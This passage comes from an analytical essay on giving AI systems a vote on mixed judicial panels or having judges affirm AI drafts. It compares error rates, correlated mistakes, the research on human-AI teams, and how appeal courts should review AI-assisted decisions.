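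It also takes less time. If the human and the AI judge disagree in 10% of cases, 100 cases need 110 human decisions instead of 200. But when they agree, no second human discusses the case with them. In the invoice case, the first human and the AI judge might both overlook the email and agree on £4,800. The second human, who might have found the email and persuaded them, would never see the file.

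| Panel | Rule | When can the AI judge's vote change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| One human, one AI | The human has the casting vote | Never |
| One human, one AI | The AI judge has the casting vote | Whenever the two disagree |
| One human, one AI | Release unless both vote to detain | When the human votes to detain |
| One human, one AI | A second human decides after a disagreement | When it disagrees with the first human and the second human agrees with it |
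| Two humans, one AI | Majority | When the humans disagree |
| One human, two AI | Majority | When the other AI judge disagrees with the human |

### How far does the comparison with lay judges hold?

German lay judges show that someone without legal training can have a full vote in a criminal court. In one common type of court, a professional judge sits with two lay judges, and all three vote on guilt and sentence. A conviction needs a two-thirds majority, so the two lay judges can convict even if the professional judge votes to acquit.

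The professional still writes the judgment, and the lay judges don't have to sign it. Because the deliberations are secret, the judgment doesn't reveal how anyone voted. A professional judge may therefore have to justify a conviction she opposed. A mixed panel could divide the work the same way, with the AI judge voting and a human judge writing the reasons.

The comparison with lay judges is a much weaker argument for giving AI a vote at all. Lay judges let the public take part in court decisions, and they bring experience that a career lawyer may lack. An AI judge offers almost the opposite, since it may know a great deal of law but is not a citizen and can never be a defendant.

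Lay judges also sit only occasionally, and different people sit in different cases. If one of them distrusts every defendant who misses a court date, the damage is limited to a few cases, whereas an AI judge with the same prejudice could sit in every courtroom in the country.

### Who writes the reasons, and who may dissent?

Writing the reasons is hardest on a panel of one human and two AI judges, where the AI judges may outvote the human. The panel could follow the German practice and make her write the judgment even when she is outvoted, but she would be publishing reasons she rejects. Publishing the AI judges' own explanation under their names would be more honest, although a language model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its vote.

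A court must also decide whether to publish dissents. In the detention case, the defendant would learn from a published dissent that one human judge wanted to release him and that the AI judge's vote sent him to jail. He would want to know that, partly because it might help him appeal. Under German-style secrecy, he might never find out.

Dissents take up human judges' time. According to research that Hasday cites, a dissent makes the majority's opinion in a US federal appeals court about 20% longer, because the majority has to answer it. Between 1990 and 2007, judges in those courts dissented in 2.6% of cases, compared with 62% at the Supreme Court, which hears far fewer cases. Hasday thinks workload explains part of the difference.

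An AI judge could write a long dissent in seconds, and its human colleagues might spend an afternoon replying. A mixed panel would probably need to limit it to a short statement or let the majority leave the AI judge's dissent unanswered.

### How judges influence one another's votes

A judge in the minority on a panel can affect how the other judges vote. Hasday reviews research on three-judge panels in the US federal appeals courts. Panels with two judges appointed by Republican presidents and one appointed by a Democrat reach less conservative decisions than panels with three Republican appointees. Majorities of Democratic appointees likewise reach less liberal decisions when the third judge is a Republican appointee.

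Part of the explanation is compromise. The majority may soften its decision to avoid the work and ill feeling a dissent would cause, and a judge may give way in one case hoping a colleague will return the favour. Another explanation is that a judge from the other side can expose a majority that ignores precedent. One study Hasday cites found that politically mixed panels follow precedent more often.

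An AI judge could probably point out that a decision departs from precedent as well as a human judge could. If two human judges both favour the café but know that the AI's dissent will cite a binding ruling against it, they have a reason to address that ruling. The AI judge might affect cases where the humans agree, even though they can outvote it.

Compromise would be harder to reproduce. An AI judge doesn't need to limit its workload or maintain relationships with colleagues over a career. To address this, Hasday's plan would program the AI justices to collect points for unanimous decisions and for opinions close to their own views. Someone would have to decide how many points to give for each. On a mixed panel, that choice would determine how readily the AI judge compromised, and it could affect results as much as the voting rule.

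### What kind of colleague would an AI judge be?

Experiments suggest that an AI judge would follow rules strictly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The file had four versions, which combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal of the defendant with a lower-court decision that either followed or departed from precedent.

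Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges had shown the reverse pattern. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it act more like the judges, but this did not work.

The judges' sensitivity to "legally irrelevant" facts may reveal either their fallibility or their wisdom, according to a newspaper column reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. Posner and Saran prefer the second interpretation. They argue that judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would have bad consequences is a strength, although it looks like a weakness.

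They also point out that law students in the earlier research decided much as GPT-4o did. They argue that GPT-4o must therefore be worse than professional judges, unless students are better than professionals. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, found this funny. The argument is weak because it assumes that experience makes judges better at this task, which is part of what the experiment should help establish. The experiment also had only 31 judges across four versions, or about eight per version if the groups were equal. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result is better evidence that an AI judge can differ systematically from human judges than of how current systems decide.

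Newer evidence from the Lemon disputes shows that a model's strictness can change from one version to the next. Ast and colleagues gave the same 99 files to Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8. The two versions agreed in 88 cases. In ten of the other eleven, the newer version ruled for the company where the older one had ruled for the customer, and the company's share of wins rose from 86% to 95%.

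In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card the customer hadn't used since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 found a strong sign of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but decided that the customer hadn't proved the claim. Lawyers could defend either approach. The test doesn't show which version was more accurate, because it compared decisions with one another and not with an independent set of correct answers.

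An AI judge that applies rules strictly could help a human judge who tends to decide cases based on sympathy. But it could be a poor tie-breaker when the human judges disagree about whether a rule is too harsh, because it would nearly always vote to apply the rule.

### The law usually requires a person

Many laws would prevent an AI system from taking a seat on a panel. In *Keep humans on the bench* (2026), Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge, cites California's constitution, under which judges are persons who must be members of the bar or former judges. Meliniotis explains that in England, the Arbitration Act 1996 treats an arbitrator's authority as personal. An English court has also held that an adjudicator in a construction dispute must do the work personally. Meliniotis concludes that English courts would probably refuse to enforce a decision made by AI alone, even if both parties had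 agreed to it.

Legislatures can amend these laws, and Broyde and Mei think American arbitration law needs no amendment. The rehearing procedure might also avoid much of the difficulty. If the first human judge and the AI judge agree, the court can issue the human's decision, and if they disagree, the second human judge decides. A human judge therefore reaches the final result in every case, and the AI system only determines which cases get a second judge. A court would still need rules that allow software to trigger a rehearing, but it might not need to appoint the software as a judge.

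### Who chooses the AI judge?

Ast and colleagues warn that a company could write a contract naming the model version most likely to favour it. A customer would probably accept the clause without noticing. Installing an update could change even a neutral court's results, as the switch from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 did in the Lemon disputes.

Kralik raises a similar concern about Learned Hand, a drafting tool that Los Angeles judges have been testing. Its maker advertises it as "built for impartiality". Kralik asks who is supposed to judge that, and how a party could find the programmers to question them. Judges can at least edit the tool's drafts to correct its mistakes, but nobody could edit the AI judge's vote on a mixed panel.

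Governments choose human judges too, often considering their politics. But a new judge joins a bench of people with different views and may disappoint whoever appointed her. Meliniotis similarly describes human bias in general as spread across many people whom parties can challenge individually. A model's bias is the same wherever a court uses it.

Ast and colleagues propose borrowing safeguards from arbitration. An institution would keep a list of approved models, each case record would include the exact version used, and a party could object to a model with a known leaning. A court could also draw a model at random from the list after the parties file their case, and test each update on closed cases before using it. If an update changed ten results in the same direction, as happened with the Lemon files, the court would have to decide which version applied the law correctly. Because this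 is a legal question, judges should answer it in public before the new version gets a vote.

### Would shared decisions hollow out judgment?

Meliniotis thinks the greatest danger to human judging comes from combining people with AI, and he mainly objects to AI that assists judges. He argues that a system that summarises the case, identifies the issues and drafts the reasons has already done much of the judging, and the person who signs becomes an editor or merely a publisher. He would let a judge use AI to help express a conclusion she has reached independently, but not to help her reach it.

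A mixed panel with sealed votes answers part of this objection, because every human judge votes before seeing the AI's vote. The AI's role is also open. Meliniotis notes that an English adjudicator may not ask a friend's opinion on a live issue without telling the parties and letting them respond. On a mixed panel, the parties would know that an AI judge was sitting and could address arguments to it.

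He also argues that once courts accept that an algorithm can help produce a judgment, they will struggle to explain why a human must have the final say, especially when AI systems become more accurate than most people. This argument applies more strongly to the panel than to a drafting tool, because a court that gives an AI system a vote has accepted its role in producing the judgment from the start.

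Professional judges in Germany have sat beside lay judges for generations without becoming unnecessary, which suggests that sharing a bench need not lead to replacement. But lay judges, unlike AI, aren't expected to become cheaper and more accurate every year. A finance ministry that compared a panel's human and AI votes could easily conclude that it was paying for two judges who usually agreed with the software.

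The human judges might also do less work. Hasday notes that members of larger panels have more reason to rely on their colleagues, because a single vote is less likely to decide the case. This is more tempting when one colleague is an AI that always reads every page. If both human judges in the invoice case skim the correspondence because they expect the AI judge to catch anything important, only one of the panel's three members has read it carefully. A court could detect this by leaving the AI judge out of a random sample of cases, without telling the human judges in advance, and comparing how thoroughly they had read the files.

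## Which design suits which severity of error?

Affirmation suits cases in which a mistake does little harm and a later order can correct it, as long as judges catch enough of the AI system's errors. A mixed panel can do better where mistakes do lasting harm, especially if its voting rule favours the less harmful mistake. Its advantage depends on how often human judges and AI systems err in the same cases. Courts have hardly measured any of this, but a hypothetical example shows which numbers matter.

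### Errors under affirmation

In this example, a court has 1,000 cases, each with two possible outcomes, only one of which is correct. The AI system is wrong in 10% of the cases, and a judge working alone is wrong in 15%. All figures in the example are invented unless they come from a named study.

Under affirmation, a wrong decision can arise in two ways. The judge may approve a wrong output, or she may override a correct one. The error rate is therefore

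e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

where e is the AI system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that judges catch, and f is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override.

Suppose judges wrongly override 3% of the 900 correct outputs, creating 27 errors. If they catch 60% of the 100 wrong outputs, 40 get through, and the court makes 67 errors in total. If they catch only 20%, 80 get through and the total is 107, which is more than the 100 errors the court would have made by issuing the AI system's outputs unread.

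To match the AI system's accuracy, the judges must catch as many errors as they create, which here means 27 of the 100 wrong outputs. Each extra percentage point of wrongful overrides adds nine errors, so judges who wrongly overrode 10% of the correct outputs would have to catch 90% of the wrong ones to break even.

Affirmation becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as AI systems improve. If a system is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases and judges override 3% of its correct outputs, the judges introduce about 29 errors. They would make the results worse even if they caught all 20 of the system's errors. A court might still want their approval for reasons of legal authority or dignity, but it could not claim that they were reducing errors.

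AI with judges' review looks much better when compared with a judge working alone. Even if the judges in the example caught nothing, the court would make 127 errors, compared with 150 without AI. A court could therefore truthfully report that its decisions had improved since it introduced AI, even though its judges' review was making them worse.

### Errors on a mixed panel

Now give the same 1,000 cases to a panel of one human and one AI judge under the rehearing procedure, in which a second human judge settles any disagreement. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give general formulas for the accuracy and cost of this procedure. The simplest version assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake by one judge doesn't make a mistake by another any more likely. The example then works out as follows:

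1. The human and the AI judge are both wrong in 15 cases (15% of 100). They agree, so nobody looks at the case again.
2. The AI judge alone is wrong in 85 cases and the human alone in 135, so they disagree in 220.
3. The second human decides those 220 cases and gets 15% of them wrong, which adds 33 errors.

Mixed panels make 48 errors in total, fewer than under affirmation even when judges catch 60% of the AI system's mistakes. But human judges have to read a full file 1,220 times, because the second judge has to read the file in every disagreement.

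| Arrangement | Wrong decisions in 1,000 cases | Full readings by human judges |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 | 0 |
| One human judge alone | 150 | 1,000 |
| Affirmation, judges catch 20% of errors | 107 | Up to 1,000 |
| Affirmation, judges catch 60% of errors | 67 | Up to 1,000 |
| One human and one AI judge, second human if they disagree | 48 | 1,220 |
| Two human judges, third human if they disagree | 61 | 2,255 |

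The all-human bench in the last row needs almost twice as many readings. It also makes more errors, because in this example the AI judge is more accurate than the human judge it replaces. If the AI judge were less accurate than the human, the all-human bench would make fewer errors but still take longer.

Whether the panel is worth its extra time depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a judge needs an hour to read a file and decide, but only 20 minutes to check a draft. Affirmation takes about 333 hours for the 1,000 cases, and the panel takes 1,220. If judges catch 20% of the AI system's errors in these quick checks, the panel avoids 59 mistakes for 887 extra hours, or about 15 hours per mistake. Few courts would spend 15 hours of a judge's time to prevent the mistake in the invoice case, where the missed email costs the café £1,200, but they might gladly do so to keep someone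 from being jailed needlessly for months.

If judges take the full hour over each draft and catch 60% of the mistakes, the panel needs only 220 extra hours and avoids 19 mistakes, or about 12 hours per mistake. The time per mistake is similar, but careful affirmation has already removed most of the mistakes the panel could have prevented.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting errors gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the 1,000 cases are detention hearings in which 500 defendants should be detained and 500 released. The human and AI judges are equally likely to err in either direction. The panel could also release defendants by default and detain one only if both judges vote for detention.

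| Rule | Wrongful detentions | Wrongful releases |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation, judges catch 20% of errors | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Affirmation, judges catch 60% of errors | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Second human decides disagreements | 24 | 24 |
| Detain only if both vote to detain | 7.5 | 117.5 |
| Detain if either votes to detain | 117.5 | 7.5 |

Requiring both votes leads to 16.5 fewer wrongful detentions than calling a second human judge, but 93.5 more wrongful releases. It therefore does less harm only if a wrongful detention is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a wrongful release (93.5 ÷ 16.5). The judge in the earlier detention example thought it was three times as bad, so by her weighting the court should call the second judge.

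The figure of 5.7 depends only on the second judge's accuracy. When the first two disagree, the court can either release the defendant automatically or ask the second judge, who is right 85% of the time and wrong 15%, and 85 ÷ 15 is about 5.7. A less reliable second judge would strengthen the case for automatic release.

The balance also changes if detention is rarely justified. With 200 defendants who should be detained and 800 who should be released, most disagreements concern people who should go free. Requiring both votes for detention then produces 12 wrongful detentions and 47 wrongful releases, compared with about 38 wrongful detentions and 10 wrongful releases with a second judge. The stricter rule now does less harm if a wrongful detention is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful release, so the judge who thinks it is three times as bad should prefer that rule. A court therefore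 needs some idea of how many defendants should be detained to choose its voting rule sensibly.

Economists have long studied the same choice in companies. Sah and Stiglitz, whose work Berger and colleagues build on, compared organisations where everyone must approve a project with those where one approval is enough. The first kind accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. Berger and colleagues add that an AI system lets an organisation adjust this balance more finely, because it can change the system's cut-off without changing the voting rule. The court should therefore choose the cut-off as openly as it chooses the rule.

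### Errors that judges share

The figure of 48 errors for the panel is based on the human and the AI judge making mistakes in different cases, but some cases are hard for everyone. If the joiner's email is on page 212 of a badly scanned bundle, a tired judge and a language model may both miss it.

Suppose the AI and the first human are both wrong in 60 cases instead of 15, with their overall error rates unchanged. They then disagree in only 130 cases. The second human gets 15% of those wrong, which adds about 20 errors, for a total of about 80. That is still better than the AI alone, but worse than affirmation by judges who catch 60% of the AI's errors. The court would also see fewer disagreements and might wrongly conclude that its panel was working well.

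Even 80 is optimistic, because it assumes that the second human finds the disputed cases no harder than others. A judge with the same training as the first human may well make the same mistake. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. If their errors had been independent, majority votes should have raised that to 75.6%, but accuracy rose only to 70.5%.

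An AI judge's mistakes might differ more from a human judge's than another human's would, which would make it a useful colleague. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared doctors with five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. Mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, an individual doctor named it 30–38% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 51% across all cases. The cases the models missed were therefore harder for doctors too, but the errors did not overlap enough to cancel the benefit of working together.

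The evidence closest to a courtroom is less favourable to mixed panels. Berger and colleagues examined six sets of human and machine decisions. In five, people agreed more with one another than with the machine, even after allowing for accuracy. In the sixth, from an experiment on predicting rearrest, people agreed slightly more with the machine. A simple formula based on age and earlier offences may resemble the way people make such predictions, and if so, giving the formula a vote adds little that a second person would not.

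The 400 people in that experiment were online workers, not judges, and they read short case files without meeting anyone. The tie-break procedure, which combined their decisions with the machine's, was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 44% fewer human decisions. The machine alone was more accurate than either.

Multiple AI judges are especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that language models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one was right.

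Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both got wrong. Zöller and colleagues found that combined models generally did at least as well as the best single model, but they weighted each model based on its past accuracy, whereas the Colombian test counted every vote equally. To set such weights, a court that wanted several AI judges would need past cases with trustworthy answers.

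### Do people and AI do better together?

Many experiments have found that a person working with AI does worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. A standard deviation measures how widely results vary, and a difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

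The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI system performed better alone. In one of the experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time and the AI system 73%. Together they scored 69%, which was worse than the system alone. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

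In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's contribution, so the analysis is mainly evidence about affirmation. On this evidence, a court whose AI system is more accurate than its judges should expect affirmation to produce fewer errors than the judges alone but more than the AI system alone, or between 100 and 150 in the invented example.

That analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Human-AI combinations did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone. AI agents found and read the papers, and the human checks were small. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI system working alone. Even so, the two analyses agree and share almost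 no studies, which is fairly strong evidence for the pattern.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This gives some support to critics who want courts to divide work between judges and AI instead of having judges check drafts. But this is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) came closest to comparing the two court designs directly. The study used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. In one arrangement, a person saw the AI system's advice and made the final decision, much like an affirming judge. In the other, a person and the AI system decided separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. No such panels met; the researchers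 calculated the panel results by combining decisions that people had already made without AI.

Separate decisions were more accurate in all ten sets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, mostly because people stubbornly kept their own answers. When they disagreed with correct AI advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who didn't know about the disagreement agreed with the AI system 71% of the time.

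But stubbornness helps when the AI system is wrong. People who had the right answer kept it despite wrong advice in 80% of cases, while the second person rejected the AI system's wrong answer in only 47%. Separate decisions did better overall because the AI systems were right 77% of the time, so there was more to gain from following them than resisting them.

We can apply these rates to the invented example, where the human and the AI judge disagree in 220 cases. The result is only a rough guide, because the original tasks were harder and the participants were not judges.

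| | AI errors that become decisions | Correct AI outputs rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 32 | 89 | 121 |
| Second human decides disagreements | 60 | 39 | 99 |

The panel makes fewer errors overall than affirmation does, but it lets through almost twice as many of the AI system's errors. This matters if those errors are the more serious ones. The risk score in the Wisconsin trial, for example, mostly erred by being too harsh. If each surviving AI error did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as each wrongly rejected output, affirmation would do less harm despite making more mistakes.

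At these rates, the panel is also hardly better than the AI alone, which makes 100 errors. The benefit depends on human judges being good at the task unaided. By Berger and colleagues' formula, the panel in the example makes fewer errors than the AI alone only if each human judge errs in fewer than 25% of cases. The separate-decision procedure did worse than advice in a few comparisons where the AI also explained its answer. All of these comparisons involved fake hotel reviews, which people identified only 51% of the time unaided.

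### What counts as an error?

These calculations assume that every case has a correct outcome and that someone can find out what it was. Hasday argues that courts can rarely show either. To prove that an AI judge is more accurate than a human one, he explains, its supporters need agreement on what the proceeding is for, a measure of whether it succeeded, and evidence that the AI judge scores better on that measure.

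Bail hearings look like a promising place to try, because a court can record who missed a hearing or was arrested again. But some critics think that a bail system should also aim to reduce racial disparities, and others object to the measures. A missed hearing may mean that the defendant fled or, as with the 22-year-old, that he was in hospital, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. In contract cases, lawyers broadly agree that a court should work out what the parties intended, but Hasday sees no way to measure how often it succeeds.

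He proposes measuring how often higher courts agree with each judge. Human and AI judges would receive cases at random, and a higher court would review a random sample of their decisions. This would let a court count errors, but only by treating the higher court's view as correct. It also would not work when the first judge's decision depends on seeing a witness, because the higher court would see only the transcript. In the invoice case, the reviewing judges could at least look for the email themselves.

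A system can also have a low error rate and still be useless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. If detention were right for 100 of the 1,000 defendants, an AI judge that always voted for release would be wrong in only 10% of cases, the same error rate as in the example, but its votes would give no useful information about anyone. A court needs separate error rates for wrongful detentions and wrongful releases.

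Human judges disagree with one another too often for anyone to treat a single judge's decision as the correct answer. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, a magistrate made the same ruling about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. By comparison, two judges who each made independent errors in 15% of cases would agree on about 75%. The matched cases were not identical, so some of the different rulings may have been justified. Still, the outcome of a second judge's review in such a court would depend heavily on who that judge was.

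Manchanda and colleagues also looked for rulings that no simple rule could explain, given how the same magistrate usually decided. They read the records for a sample of these rulings, and every one involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database didn't contain. An AI judge that worked only from the database would probably get such cases wrong. A human judge who held a hearing might notice the missing or incorrect information, which is a good reason to give the human and the AI judge different ways of learning about a case.

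### Sorting cases by severity

A court can use different designs for different decisions. It can first ask whether a later order could undo a mistake, and then whether one of the two possible mistakes is clearly worse.

| Type of case | Can a later order undo a mistake? | Is one mistake clearly worse? | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The café's £4,800 invoice | Yes, by repayment | No | Affirmation, if judges catch enough errors |
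| A £5 million building claim | Partly, but a company may fail first | No | A second human judge decides disagreements |
| Detention before trial | No | Usually wrongful detention | Detention only if human and AI both vote for it |
| Removing a child from home | No | No, both can do grave harm | Human judges decide, and AI has no vote |

Money is easier to restore than liberty, but the amount alone is a poor guide to how severe an error is. A wrong judgment for £4,800 could close a struggling café before anyone corrected the mistake. Courts could reduce this risk by delaying payment for a few weeks when a party shows that paying immediately would cause serious hardship.

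The detention rule also needs exceptions. For the 22-year-old charged with burglary, a wrongful release would probably lead to a missed hearing or another theft. If a defendant has threatened to kill his former partner, a wrongful release could be fatal. In that case, neither wrongful release nor wrongful detention is clearly less harmful, so a second human judge is safer than automatic release.

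In child welfare cases, people often disagree about what the right outcome would have been, even years later. A court therefore could not establish how often the AI judge was wrong, so it could not show that the AI judge's vote helped. If the court has time for a second opinion, it should get one from another human judge.

Consent can justify giving an AI system a greater role in minor cases, because the parties accept the risk themselves. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests starting with cases like his own traffic ticket, for which he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". He proposes a test in which the parties agree to an AI judge but can appeal to a human. Hasday also thinks courts should test AI judges in lower-stakes cases before using them more widely.

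The results of these pilots might not apply to everyone, because people who choose an AI judge may have simpler cases or more confidence in computers than people who refuse. Consent also means little if the alternative is an 18-month wait for a human judge. Handling traffic tickets well is very little evidence that a system can decide who should be detained.

A pilot also has to be large enough. If the AI system is wrong in 10% of cases, a pilot with 100 cases will contain only about ten errors, too few to show whether judges catch enough of them to break even.

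Minor cases can also add up to serious harm. If every small-claims court used the same system and it wrongly ignored late complaints that the seller had accepted, 10,000 customers might each lose £1,200, or £12 million altogether. Few would think £1,200 worth fighting over, so the mistake could last for years. Hasday similarly argues that one mistake in programming an automated baseball umpire would do more damage than any single mistake by a human umpire. He considers this the strongest objection to automated umpires, but thinks it applies only to calls where the rules leave room for judgment.

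His answer is less convincing for courts, because a system can also repeat a mistake where the rules are clear. The missing email is a factual mistake, and the law on it may be settled. But a court that logs which version of the system it used can search for every affected case and offer repayment in each one. It could hardly do the same for mistakes scattered among hundreds of human judges. The severity of a repeated error therefore depends partly on how soon the court finds it, so courts have reason to audit random samples of even the smallest claims.

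The EU's AI Act already adjusts human review to severity in one area. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a security camera, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception because a false match can do great harm in those areas.

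Suppose a system proposes 1,000 matches, 100 of them wrong, and each reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but also rejects 3% of the correct ones. With one reviewer, 40 false matches get through and 27 true ones are lost. If two reviewers must both confirm a match, and their errors are independent, only 16 false matches get through but about 53 true ones are lost. The total number of mistakes hardly changes, from 67 to 69, but the second reviewer is still worthwhile because arresting the wrong person is worse than missing a match.

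A court that kept the affirmation design could require two judges to approve any AI recommendation to detain. The second judge would have to decide without knowing the first judge's decision.

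## What can an appeal correct under each design?

An appeal can correct some of a first court's mistakes, including those that began with an AI system. It works best on mistakes that are visible in the judgment, such as an invented precedent. Omissions by an AI system are hard to correct on appeal, because the judgment may read well without the missing material and the appeal court rarely knows what the system produced. A mixed panel gives the appeal court more information than affirmation does, since its votes show where the human and AI judges disagreed. Courts could also have a human judge decide only the points that a party disputes in an AI system's proposal. That would save judges more time than either design, but it relies on the parties being able to spot mistakes.

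### How much weight does the first decision get?

The *standard of review* is the weight that an appeal court gives to the decision under appeal. American courts use three main standards:

- *De novo review* applies to questions of law. The appeal court decides the question afresh, for example whether a seller can give up the protection of a seven-day complaint term.
- *Clear error* applies to findings of fact. The appeal court accepts a finding, such as whether the joiner agreed to a late complaint, unless it is firmly convinced that the finding is wrong.
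- *Abuse of discretion* applies where the law leaves the judge a choice, such as whether to allow more time for evidence. The appeal court steps in only if the choice was unreasonable.

*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) explains these differences by who is better placed to decide. A trial judge watches the witnesses give evidence, while appeal judges are well suited to pure questions of law. The US Supreme Court gave further reasons in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a job discrimination case. Trial judges gain experience in finding facts, and repeating their work takes a lot of court resources but adds little accuracy. The Court therefore required appeal courts to defer even to findings based entirely on documents.

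Some of these reasons for deference don't apply when an AI system did the analysis. Nobody gave evidence in person in the invoice case, so the judge was no better placed to assess the evidence than an appeal court would be. Her experience supports deference only if she used it by reading the correspondence herself. Repeating the analysis would take the same resources whoever did it first, so that reason still applies.

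If witnesses do appear, a judge who watched the 22-year-old explain his missed court date has an advantage over the appeal court, but an AI judge that voted based on a transcript does not, because the appeal judges can read the same transcript.

### Schlegel's case for fresh review

In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, the Louisiana appeal judge Scott Schlegel suggests extending de novo review to every part of a decision in which AI played a role. Appeal courts already review questions of law afresh, so the change would affect findings of fact, rulings on evidence and awards of damages. Schlegel questions why a court would ever defer to an AI system. He argues that an appeal court can't see how the system weighed the evidence and usually can't inspect its training data, so a hidden bias could survive a deferential review.

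Cohen and colleagues, writing mainly about medicine, give a possible answer, which is to match the standard of review to the decision-maker's strengths. If the question is purely about accuracy, such as whether to flag a spot on an X-ray, and the AI system is better at it than people, a human reviewer should correct only clear errors. If the complaint is that the model is unfair or measures the wrong thing, people should consider the issue afresh. A court could apply this approach only if it knew the system's error rate, which courts can seldom establish.

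Schlegel accepts that wider review would give appeal courts more work and could slow cases down. For example, at the earlier figures of an hour to decide a case and 20 minutes to check a draft, checking drafts saves a court about 667 hours over 1,000 cases. If the parties appeal 100 of those cases, and fresh review takes each of three appeal judges an hour instead of 20 minutes, the appeals need 200 extra hours. Fresh review would use up all the time saved only if parties appealed at least one case in three.

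A bigger problem is that the rule would discourage judges from disclosing that they used AI, because their findings would then face a tougher review than those of a colleague who used it and kept quiet. The label "AI-assisted" also covers both a judge who asked for a list of dates and one who signed a complete draft written by AI.

Fresh review would also make little difference in the case of the missing email. Once the café points to the email, a finding that the joiner never accepted the late complaint is probably a clear error, which an appeal court could correct even under a more deferential standard. The standard matters more in a close case, for instance if the joiner had written only "let me see what I can do".

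### Is an affirmed judgment the judge's own?

One reply to Schlegel is that an affirmed judgment needs no special standard, because the judge adopted it as her own by signing it. Birss, an appeal judge, took this view of his ChatGPT paragraph.

American law supports the reply. In *Anderson*, the trial judge asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the findings. The Supreme Court criticised judges who copy such drafts word for word, but held that the findings are still the court's own and that the clear error standard applies. It is hard to see why an appeal court that defers to findings written by an interested lawyer should refuse to do so when software wrote them.

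The losing side in *Anderson*, however, knew who had written the draft and had a chance to respond to it, while the café wouldn't know that a draft existed. The Supreme Court could also see that the judge had not adopted everything the lawyer proposed, but an appeal court can't compare a judgment with an AI draft it has never seen.

A sensible compromise would make the standard of review depend on evidence of the judge's own work. If the court's records show that she reached a view before she opened the draft, the appeal court would give her findings the usual deference. If they show that she opened the draft first and changed nothing, it would review afresh any findings based on documents. This would give judges a reason to keep good records rather than hide their use of AI.

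### Appeals over a judge's use of AI

In the Mississippi case, Judge Wingate replaced his temporary order, which contained AI-made errors, and then issued a longer-lasting injunction against the state's diversity law in August 2025. In October 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit set the injunction aside and gave the case to another judge.

The appeal court held that Wingate had misapplied the law, which would probably have been enough to overturn the injunction. The AI errors mattered most in the decision to replace him. According to passages of the opinion in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), he had removed the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. The appeal judges expected him to find it hard to set his first view aside.

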